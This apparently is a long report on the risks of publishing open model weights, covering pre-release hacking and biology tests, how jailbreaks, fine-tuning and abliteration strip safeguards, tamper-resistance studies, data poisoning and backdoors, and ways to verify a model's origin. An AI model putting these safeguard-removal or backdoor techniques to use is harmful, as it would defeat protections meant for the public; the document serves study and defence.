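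The assumption that better models won't tip the balance has also weakened. In April 2026 the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. That month, Lambert expected the cost of running such a model to limit how far the danger would spread. He guessed that an open-weight equivalent of Mythos would need about a hundred high-end processors, at roughly $10,000 a day. That would deter most teenagers but not a well-funded criminal group. Cost may not deter anyone for long, since AISI estimates that a full attempt on its simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro.

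The risk of people using models to find and exploit security holes can therefore no longer safely be assumed to be low. How much it has risen depends on how quickly defenders use the same tools to repair their systems, which AISI did not measure.

The same steps can give a very different result for another danger. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from open image models that people use to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. These models had already caused documented harm, ran on ordinary laptops, and had safeguards that users could easily get around. Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly completed some of the steps. This explains part of the disagreement about open weights, because researchers who describe what a model can do and researchers who measure the risk it adds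 can reach different conclusions and both be right.

The framework has a serious weakness when developers use it to decide on releases, because the baseline keeps rising. If each new model adds 5% to the existing risk, and each developer considers 5% acceptable, the risk is 63% higher after ten releases. OpenAI reasoned this way in 2025, when it released gpt-oss after deliberately training a copy to do harm and finding that copy not substantially more dangerous than existing models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise this as a moving target that OpenAI set for itself without outside oversight. NTIA had already warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another.

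Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method covers only dangers somebody has already thought of and provides no way to weigh the harm of a release against its benefits. The method addresses only deliberate misuse, so a model with a low marginal risk could still contain a backdoor.

### What the US government concluded in 2024

NTIA's report was the US government's first thorough answer to the question of how open model weights should be. President Biden requested it in an October 2023 executive order, and NTIA received 332 public comments. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open-weight models than for closed models, for other technologies such as search engines, and for models already in circulation.

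By that test, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to collect evidence on their risks and stay ready to restrict some models later. At the time, it judged that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did.

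President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. Later that year, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make such weapons. The developers NTIA cited as examples of publishing weights were all American or European, but the two leading open-weight models that AISI tested in 2026 both came from China. NTIA had predicted that restrictions in the United States would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights.

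Two parts of the report have aged well. NTIA recommended tracking how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. AISI now does this for hacking, and CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has joined AISI in testing Kimi K3. NTIA also warned that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive only after the model had been published. A government that only monitors can then do little about the copies already in circulation, which is the best argument for testing models before release.

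### Tiered release

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that openness should be a matter of degree rather than a choice between open and closed, depending on how dangerous a model is and how well its developer can show that it is safe. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model crosses a danger threshold but is valuable to science, the developer could let approved researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to medical data. Others could experiment in a sandbox, an online environment where they use the model without holding the weights. A model too dangerous for any of these arrangements would remain unpublished.

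Two models released in 2025 illustrate how inconsistent current practice is. Anthropic kept Opus 4 closed and warned that it might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which scored higher on a general measure of ability. The comparison shows that one developer can publish what another might consider too risky, and that outsiders have no common standard for judging either decision. It doesn't prove that R1 was dangerous, because general ability is not the same as skill at making weapons.

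The tier for approved researchers is the weakest. Meta tried something similar with its first LLaMA model in early 2023, and the weights soon leaked. One dishonest or careless researcher can turn a restricted release into a permanent public one. A sandbox avoids this because the researchers never hold the weights. Mowshowitz describes another proposal, from Neil Chowdhury and others, to let researchers study a model's internal workings without putting the weights online. He thinks this can be a better trade-off than publication, but warns that the weights might still leak. Under either arrangement, the developer still decides who can study the model.

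Thresholds would also be hard to enforce across borders. Özcan and colleagues propose that government safety institutes set them with specialists in fields such as biosecurity, but a developer in a country without such rules could ignore them. Amodei's proposal has the same problem. He concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and hopes China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, which threaten it too.

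Özcan and colleagues also accept that a strict policy might one day leave most of the world without the most capable models. That is the concentration of power the signatories warn about, and no set of tiers removes it. Governments would have to decide whether a given danger is worse than that concentration of power.

A tier based only on weights may also be too simple. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), writing in the *Wisconsin Law Review*, divide openness into computing power, data, source code, weights and system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). Publishing the training data would help auditors look for the source of a backdoor, but Özcan and colleagues warn that it can also make a model easier to retrain for harm. A developer might reasonably show the data only to auditors.

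### Who profits from which answer

Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run downloaded models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers. Free models make both more attractive. Hugging Face, another signatory, distributes the models, and hundreds of smaller signatories would like to build products without paying a frontier developer for every request. Mowshowitz says such companies want other people's products to become cheap while keeping their own profitable. OpenAI and Google have less to gain because they compete with open models, though he thinks they lose nothing by signing.

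Anthropic has a commercial interest on the other side. Open models undercut its prices, and Amodei acknowledges that a ban on Chinese ones would protect American AI companies from competition. The White House has accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distillation, that is, by training it on the outputs of another model, Anthropic's Fable. The Next Web concludes that Anthropic is the only company in the dispute with a direct commercial injury. Amodei also wants the government to stop large-scale distillation and keep advanced chips out of China, both of which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. But the mandatory tests he proposes would also apply to Anthropic's own models.

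Researchers are not entirely independent either. Some of Kapoor's co-authors worked at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all publish models, although the paper gives their personal views. Because every side has money at stake, a party's motives are a poor guide to whether its argument is right.

### Where the parties agree

The signatories, Amodei, and Özcan and colleagues all oppose a general ban on open weights and agree that nobody can recall weights after publication. In their letter, the signatories describe the risks as "real and distinct" and admit that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. No one in the dispute argues that a model is safe merely because it is closed. Amodei wants the same tests for open and closed models, but would exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities.

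The letter and Amodei both say, in almost the same words, that targeted legal and commercial measures should deal with abuses of distillation. They may still disagree about what counts as an abuse, since the signatories are more concerned with protecting distillation as a normal technique.

The sides come closest to agreeing on testing. The signatories praise rigorous evaluation and red-teaming, and the Linux Foundation says that openness alone does not guarantee trust. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told reporters that he was open to mandatory testing before release, but that the "right version matters a lot". Lambert, who opposes general restrictions, accepts that publishing a model's weights might be morally questionable if its hacking ability is above some level. They still disagree about whether the law should require the tests, who should run them, and which results should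 stop a developer from publishing.

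## Testing a model before its weights are published

Nobody has yet settled on a standard procedure for testing a model before its weights are published, as Casper and colleagues note, but the tests reported so far suggest a sensible order for the developer:

1. Measure what the model can do in dangerous fields, such as hacking and biology.
2. Measure how well its safeguards hold against someone who only types prompts.
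3. Modify a copy as an attacker would, and measure its abilities again.
4. Compare the results with those of models that people can already get.
5. Publish the weights, release the model in stages, or keep it closed.

A developer whose model is much less capable than those already available could reasonably stop after the first step. All of these steps concern misuse, not backdoors.

### Measuring dangerous abilities

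Hacking is the easiest danger to test, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights, ran them on its own servers and used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The benchmark has 41 recent security holes in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each hole, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. Each hole has 16 milestones, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes, and the score is the percentage of milestones reached.

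GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, while the closed models Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored 38.1%, 40.7% and 57.2%. CAISI tested the closed models without their usual filters to measure their ability. Across all its hacking tests, it judged GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Z.ai had published no hacking results of its own. It had released the weights on June 16, three weeks before the date on CAISI's report, so the assessment came too late to affect the release.

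Outsiders were able to test Kimi K3 earlier. Moonshot began offering the model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2's score is slightly higher than in CAISI's own report, so a difference of two or three points between reports probably means little, but Kimi K3's lead is larger than that. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious milestone, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20.

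The two institutes also tested the models on the 32-step attack on a simulated company network described earlier. They gave each model initial access to the network and a limit of 100 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the leading American models to step 28.5. TechInformed adds that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 probably takes less than half the total work.

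Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This proves that it can do so, at least on a network with no defenders, but its true success rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%. The two best closed models succeeded six and seven times out of ten.

These results were preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports tests that the security company Irregular ran on a copy it hosted itself. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had solved one. Kimi K3 solved none of the harder tasks, which involve open-ended research into security holes in real software.

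Biology tests must use stand-ins because nobody can safely ask a model for a pathogen and check whether it works. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe one that OpenAI built. Specialists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves that were not available online. They then introduced mistakes and asked the model what had gone wrong. A model that does well could help someone overcome one common obstacle, but that person would still be far from having a finished weapon.

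### Why a prompt-only test gives a lower bound

CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covered the model's abilities and political censorship but not its safeguards against misuse. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 covers both abilities and safeguards. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which require working attacks but don't state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

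CAISI calls these results a "lower bound" on misuse. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests. A customer of a closed service, who can only send prompts, gets five answers, plus any that a jailbreak adds. Someone with the weights can send the same prompts, but can also remove the refusals and perhaps get all 100 answers. The prompt-only test therefore shows the least that an attacker could get from the weights. A higher refusal rate hinders people who use the model unmodified, but does little to stop anyone willing to modify it.

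CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with its trained safeguards removed. This hardly matters for the ExploitBench tasks, since the model refused none of them, but it matters much more for the biology questions, where readers can infer almost nothing about a modified copy from the published rates.

Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. A copy that OpenAI trained to comply and to be better at biology scored above human experts. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without their safeguards, using two model families with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights. The difference in dangerous ability grew with model size, so tests that only prompt the model are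 likely to become less informative as open models improve.

Attackers also don't have to modify a model themselves, because they can download one that has already been modified. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) covers 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face and identifies a growing number of models altered to get around their safeguards. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, published the first results of a benchmark that measures how readily models help terrorists. The abliterated models, whose refusals had been removed, had almost no guardrails left.

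### Testing a modified copy

OpenAI ran a fuller test on gpt-oss-120b before publishing the weights in August 2025, by trying to make the model as dangerous as it could. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but could not have built such a model from scratch. They rewarded a copy for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, with little loss of general ability. They then trained copies further, in biology with a web browser and in hacking on 264 practice challenges.

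The modified model improved substantially on many of the tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer and partly because the biology training had made it better at biology. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On one test it scored one point higher than a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 without refusals, and on the others it scored lower.

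After the hacking training, the model scored slightly higher on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 did better. None of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures were unrelated to security. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code in private, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

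OpenAI had set a threshold in advance, called High capability. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified copies stayed below this threshold in both fields.

That conclusion is fairly convincing for gpt-oss at the time. OpenAI used its best training methods, which most attackers don't have, and an outside organisation, SecureBio, also tested the model's biology skills. But an attacker might do better with more data, better supporting software, or further pretraining on the biology texts that OpenAI had left out. The hacking result is weak evidence about newer models. A general weakness at long tasks held gpt-oss back, and Kimi K3's completed network attack suggests that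 open models have since become much better at them.

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model for which anyone had reported such a pre-release test. The terrorism benchmark in CTC Sentinel later tested modified models, but these were already in circulation. Developers may have run tests without publishing them, but outsiders can't give them credit for those.

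### Comparing with what people already have

OpenAI also assessed marginal risk, meaning whether gpt-oss would add much to the biological abilities of open models. On most of its biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. On SecureBio's tests, the modified copy scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publication might add a small amount of risk.

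OpenAI modified only its own model, so the comparison was uneven. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, since an attacker could have improved DeepSeek R1 too. Modifying every model in the same way would be fairer but would multiply the work. The set of rival models also changes quickly, and two of the open models in OpenAI's comparison came out too late for SecureBio to include.

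Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, on both of the joint tests, but Moonshot published the weights anyway. A developer that relied only on comparison with existing open-weight models would have had a reason to hesitate, while one that relied only on a threshold might have gone ahead, depending on where it set the threshold. Wallace and colleagues recommend using both because the baseline for comparison keeps rising.

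### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

If the modified copy does too well at step 3, the developer may be able to train a model that is harder to misuse before deciding whether to publish. The most promising way so far is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that there is less for an attacker to recover.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts related to biological threats. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter version of the filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents, including many harmless ones. In the other version, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing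 power needed for training.

The researchers tested the models on harmless biology that is close to weapons knowledge. On the harder version of the test, in which the model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. These models resisted the fine-tuning far better than models with other protections, and people can usually undo those protections within a few hundred steps.

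Filtering failed when the researchers put the information in the prompt. Given a summary of a scientific paper, the filtered models could answer questions about it, as a chatbot with a search engine could. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper doesn't need the model much. That is true for simple facts, but less true for a long project in which the model has to combine many papers. The researchers could reduce the problem by also training the model to process dangerous topics badly, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

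It is also unclear how much 10,000 steps would deter attackers. The researchers' attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars, and nobody knows how hard it would be to collect suitable text.

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered the pretraining data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the text from several biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar ability trained without the same reduction, and found that gpt-oss's biology scores were still about what one would expect from its general ability. O'Brien and colleagues may have got a better result because halving the text on a subject is a much weaker measure than removing it, but OpenAI did not publish enough detail about its filter for outsiders to be sure.

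Filtering training data also suits some dangers better than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that it works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simple tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to help with crimes. They regard it as an open question whether filtering works for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Results for language models may not carry over to models trained on DNA and proteins. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that common techniques could recover harmful knowledge from such models, even though the developers had filtered the data.

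### Training a model to resist tampering

Another approach is to leave the knowledge in the model and try to make the refusals hard to remove. Developers often report that these methods withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, the best of them last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with many settings for each. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a model that complies but gives useless answers is not much use to a criminal.

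Attackers could push all 21 models above 0.74, including five with special protection against tampering. The best of these five, which used a method called TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But even before anyone tampered with it, it scored only about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model, so few people would choose to use it. Most of the models in the study had no more than 8 billion weights, but models with 32 billion and 70 billion were just as vulnerable in smaller trials.

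Some protection survived a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data in which only 2% of examples were harmful. On one model, a method called Booster cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help someone modifying a model in good faith whose dataset contains a few harmful examples, but it would not stop someone trying to remove the safeguards, since none of the methods withstood a full-strength attack.

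### Training in removable modules

Filtering virology out of a model's training data makes the model safer to publish but less useful to a vaccine laboratory, and training a separate model for each group of users costs too much. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a method for avoiding both problems, developed at the AI company AE Studio with Anthropic. In Anthropic's reply to the open letter, Amodei mentions their work as a promising way to make open weights safer.

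In one design, the model has a large core and a small module for each dangerous subject. Training on a virology text always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the core, so virology knowledge collects in the module. The developer can then delete the module and publish the rest, while keeping the complete model on its own servers for approved laboratories.

Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. In their main experiment, the removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and one training run replaced five. The method did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels. Filtering then lets unlabelled virology texts into the core, whereas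 a module that already specialises in virology tends to absorb them.

The deletion is incomplete. In the test with missing labels, the model without its modules predicted texts on the deleted subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. With filtering, the figure was 85%. Part of what remains is general skill with language, which helps with texts on any subject. Roland and colleagues caution that, after deletion, larger models are still better at the deleted subjects than smaller ones, even though they fall further behind a complete model of the same size.

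The deleted knowledge stayed mostly deleted when the researchers tried to restore it, but they used only about 500,000 tokens of text per subject. O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 600 times as much to attack their filtered models. Until someone tries a comparable attack, there is no good reason to rely on modules alone to protect a dangerous model. The researchers also have not tested what happens when a developer then trains such a model to follow instructions, as nearly all developers do. Anthropic has not used the method in its commercial models.

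### Full release, staged release or none

A developer can publish the weights if a modified copy of the model stays well below the danger threshold and adds little to what people can already download. If a modified copy clearly crosses the threshold, the developer should not publish the weights. Staged release is for the cases in between, when the tests are reassuring but the developer doesn't fully trust them.

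In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually and watches how people use the model. It might begin with a small group of testers, then open an online service, then let customers fine-tune the model on its servers, and publish the weights last. The fine-tuning stage is especially informative because it shows how people would change the model while the developer can still withdraw it. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer using the stage this way would not want to block harmful training data, since it needs to see realistic misuse. Staged release could still miss a careful attacker who behaves well until the weights are published.

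Some technical arrangements fall between an online service and full publication. The developer can give users part of the model and keep the remaining layers on its own server, so that nobody can run the model without the developer's cooperation. This makes the model slower, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, especially if it is small. Another option is to lock the model to particular secure hardware, which few users have. A third is to publish the weights in encrypted form, but current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a modern language model has.

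Kimi K3 was in effect a staged release, with only eleven days planned between the online service and the weights. That was long enough for UK AISI and CAISI to run some hacking tests, but they reported no biology tests and no tests of a modified copy. Moonshot had set the date for the weights before they published their results, and a staged release gives real protection only if the developer is willing to postpone the next stage.

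## Establishing where a model came from

A developer's tests before release apply only to the developer's own files. A buyer, such as the software company that wants a coding assistant, has a copy of those files, often from an account that repackages other people's models. The company should first find out whether the copy matches the original and, if not, who changed it. Help Net Security reports that joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA also puts checking a model's origin before testing its behaviour, because testing cannot establish what a file is.

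### Hashes and signatures

The simplest check is to compare the cryptographic hashes mentioned earlier. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. Changing one weight gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code, so files with matching hashes are the same.

The buyer has to get the original model's hash from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who uploads an altered model can publish a matching hash beside it. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that a checksum supplied with a malicious file does not show that the file is harmless.

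A digital signature solves this problem by linking the hash to a publisher. The publisher computes the signature with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the private key, an attacker cannot make a valid signature for an altered file.

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into word fragments. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's standard format for signing these files together. The publisher lists every file with its hash and signs the list, so a change to any listed file can be detected.

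Publishers can sign models with their own long-lived keys, but anyone who steals a key can sign anything in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, reduces this risk. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that links a key to that account. The certificate expires soon after the publisher signs the model. A public log keeps a permanent record of the signature, which helps a company notice if an employee has secretly signed a model in its name.

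The software company would check a model signed this way as follows:

1. Download the model and its signature file.
2. Find out from the developer's own website which account should have signed the model, and which login provider runs that account.
3. Give both names to the verification program. It checks that Sigstore issued the certificate to that account, that the public log contains the signature, and that the signature fits the list of hashes, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*.
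4. Let the program compute the hash of each downloaded file and compare it with the list. If any check fails, do not load the model.

Buyers need the second step because an attacker can sign an altered model from their own account, and that signature will be valid.

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Signatures help less with modified copies. Quantizing a model changes its files, so the original signature no longer matches them and the buyer has to rely on whoever quantized the model. This affects many people, since Hugging Face (2026) reports that individuals and small groups who compress and redistribute models now determine much of what typical users can run.

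A valid signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the publisher was honest or that the training data was clean. If a developer plants a backdoor and then signs the model, the model will still pass every check above.

### Files that run code

The company should also check the file format before loading anything. Pickle, a format for saving data in the programming language Python, is risky because it stores instructions for rebuilding the data, and these instructions can call other functions on the computer. They normally rebuild tables of weights, but in a malicious file they might start a program that steals passwords before the model has produced any text.

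Hugging Face developed a format called safetensors to prevent this. A safetensors file begins by listing each table of weights with its name, dimensions, type of number and position in the file. The rest of the file is the weights. The loading program only has to read numbers into memory and doesn't carry out any instructions from the file.

This protection covers only the weights file. Some models come with separate Python files that define an unusual architecture, and letting the loading program run them carries much the same risk as loading a Pickle file.

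### A bill of materials

A signature identifies one publisher, but several organisations may have contributed to a fine-tuned model. Software companies often keep a list of a product's components, called a software bill of materials. In 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA already wanted these lists to cover AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026).

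In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of national cybersecurity agencies, recommended 50 fields for AI systems. The table groups these fields and gives example entries for an invented company, Northgate, that has fine-tuned one of Alibaba's coding models.

| Fields | Northgate's entry |
|---|---|
| **The list itself:** author, signature, version, time | Northgate security team; signature attached; version 1.0; 1 December 2026 |
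| Data format and tool, with the version of each; stage at which the author made the list | CycloneDX 1.6; in-house script 2.1; after training |
| Relationships between components | Northgate Coder derives from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct |
| **System:** name, producer, version, time, components | Northgate Assistant 3.0; Northgate; 1 December 2026; one model, a code editor plug-in and a search index |
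| Data flow; use of data | Editor to Northgate's server and back; logs kept for 30 days, no training on customers' code |
| Inputs and outputs; intended use | Text and code in both directions; programming help for banks |
| **Model:** name, identifier, version, time, producer | Northgate Coder; internal number NC-7; version 1.2; 20 November 2026; Alibaba (base), Northgate (fine-tuning) |
| Description, including ancestry and limitations | Fine-tune of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct; unreliable on older banking languages |
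| Hash and hash method | 9f2c…e41b; SHA-256 |
| Properties; inputs and outputs | Transformer with about 7.6 billion weights; text only |
| Training | Alibaba's pretraining and instruction training, then Northgate's fine-tuning on examples |
| Licence; external references | Apache 2.0; link to Alibaba's model page |
| **Datasets:** name, identifier, description, content | Northgate Reviews, NR-3: 18,000 corrected programs for fine-tuning. Alibaba's training data: unknown |
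| Hash; provenance | 41d7…08ac; 15,000 examples from Northgate staff, 3,000 from a public dataset by an unknown author |
| Statistics, sensitivity, related software and datasets, licence | Median of 60 lines; confidential; in-house labelling tool; internal use only |
| **Infrastructure:** software and hardware | Inference server and its libraries; link to a hardware list |
| **Security:** controls, certifications, policy, known vulnerabilities | No internet access for the model; none; link to security contact; link to vulnerability list |
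| **Performance:** security tests and operation | Result of a prompt-injection test; 99.9% uptime |

SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, are two formats that let software read such lists automatically. Both have fields for models and datasets.

If someone later discovers poisoned examples in the public dataset, Northgate can use its records to find every model it trained on them. For this to work at scale, the G7 group advises connecting the lists to tools that track vulnerabilities. The group also considered including a field for how independently a system can act, which affects how much damage a backdoor can do, but left it out.

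The recommendations are voluntary, and the entries are only as reliable as the person who writes them. Northgate filled in its list honestly, but the list is still missing Alibaba's training data. A dishonest company could leave out the base model as well.

### Composer 2 and its hidden parent

In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model, without disclosing that it was built on another company's model. Within hours, a developer called Fynn recorded Cursor's network traffic and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Cursor then confirmed that the base was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake.

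Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model and says the company chose it after internal tests of coding knowledge and running speed. Cursor had used it under a commercial arrangement, and Moonshot publicly welcomed the result. About three quarters of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into Cursor's own training. handyai's *Model Drop* (2026) puts the figure at 85% for Composer 2.5, which was released in May on the same base.

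Nobody has shown that Composer 2 contains a backdoor, but if someone found one in Kimi K2.5, Composer's customers would need to know that their model might have inherited it and that further training might not have removed it. Some customers also have rules about Chinese suppliers. The House Homeland Security Committee and another US House committee investigated Cursor's use of Chinese models. The Homeland Security Committee warns that companies can adapt and rename a model and put it in other products without disclosing its origin.

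Fynn's discovery depended on an oversight. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception with its previous model, and soon blocked it again. A company that wanted to hide its base model could also rename it. Buyers therefore need tests that don't depend on a supplier's cooperation or mistakes.

### Testing ancestry

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed a test that needs only the weights of two models. A language model processes text in a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to a running list of *d* numbers. Multiplying a block's output weights by its input weights gives a square table, or matrix, *M*, with *d* rows. The researchers split it into two parts:

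*M* = (*t*/*d*) *I* + *E*

Here *t* is the sum of the numbers on *M*'s diagonal, and *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Training tends to produce the *I* part in any model of this type, so it isn't evidence of shared ancestry. The remainder, *E*, is specific to one training run. The test matches up the blocks of the two models, measures how close the two remainders in each pair are in direction, and averages the results. A score near 1 means shared ancestry, and a score near 0 means none.

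Meta's Llama-2-7B scored 0.995 and 0.996 against two models fine-tuned from it, and 0.336 against CodeLlama, which had much more additional training. Seven unrelated models with the same dimensions scored below 0.001. The test counts two models as related if they score higher than every unrelated model in the comparison. With only seven unrelated models, the formal guarantee is weak, limiting the probability of a false match to at most one in eight, but the large gap between the scores is stronger evidence than that figure suggests.

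A dishonest uploader can disguise a copied model by rearranging its internal units, which leaves the outputs unchanged. In trials on four model families, this removed more than 93% of the signal from a simple comparison of weights but did not affect Thakur and Khoury's score. In a small test network, an attacker willing to damage the model could push the score down to the threshold at a 1.5% loss of performance, and reliably below it at a 12% loss.

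The test works only on models with the same number of blocks and the same *d*, and it cannot show which of two related models was derived from the other. It does not detect distillation into a model trained from scratch, because such a model inherits no weights. It could not settle the White House's accusation that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable.

Cursor keeps Composer 2's weights private, so outsiders would have to work from its outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes sending many varied prompts to the suspect model, the supposed parent and several unrelated models. If the suspect model's outputs match the supposed parent's significantly more often than they match those of any unrelated model, the suspect model probably descends from the supposed parent.

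Signals that are easier to collect can mislead. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) compared the number of word fragments (tokens) that a service reports for each prompt, since related models often split text in the same way. This separated related from unrelated models perfectly on the 12 pairs used to set the threshold. Chen could score only six of 12 new pairs because of missing data and usage limits, and the test missed two of the four related pairs among those six.

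A simpler question is whether a reseller's customers are getting the model they pay for. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that compares a service's answers with the genuine model's on numerical facts that the genuine model barely knows. Seven of the 28 services tested gave answers inconsistent with the model they advertised.

### What published training data adds

An auditor who has the training data can look for poisoned examples, but finding 250 bad documents among hundreds of millions is nearly hopeless without knowing what to look for. The data becomes much more useful once a model has misbehaved, because the auditor can search for the phrase or topic involved and see who supplied the text. With the training data, outsiders could have checked whether the training tasks in the Alibaba case described earlier stored files on Alibaba's servers.

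Published training data also makes a stronger ancestry test possible. The test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on models memorizing recent training examples better than earlier ones. If the original developer shuffled the data, only a descendant of the original model should systematically predict the later examples better. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the chance that an unrelated model would show so strong a pattern was about one in 100 million or less.

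The test requires the text and order of the training examples. It also requires a service that reveals the probability its model assigns to a given text, or that provides enough answers to estimate it. An auditor might also use the test to check whether a developer trained on the data it published. The test could not rule out that the developer had also used other data.

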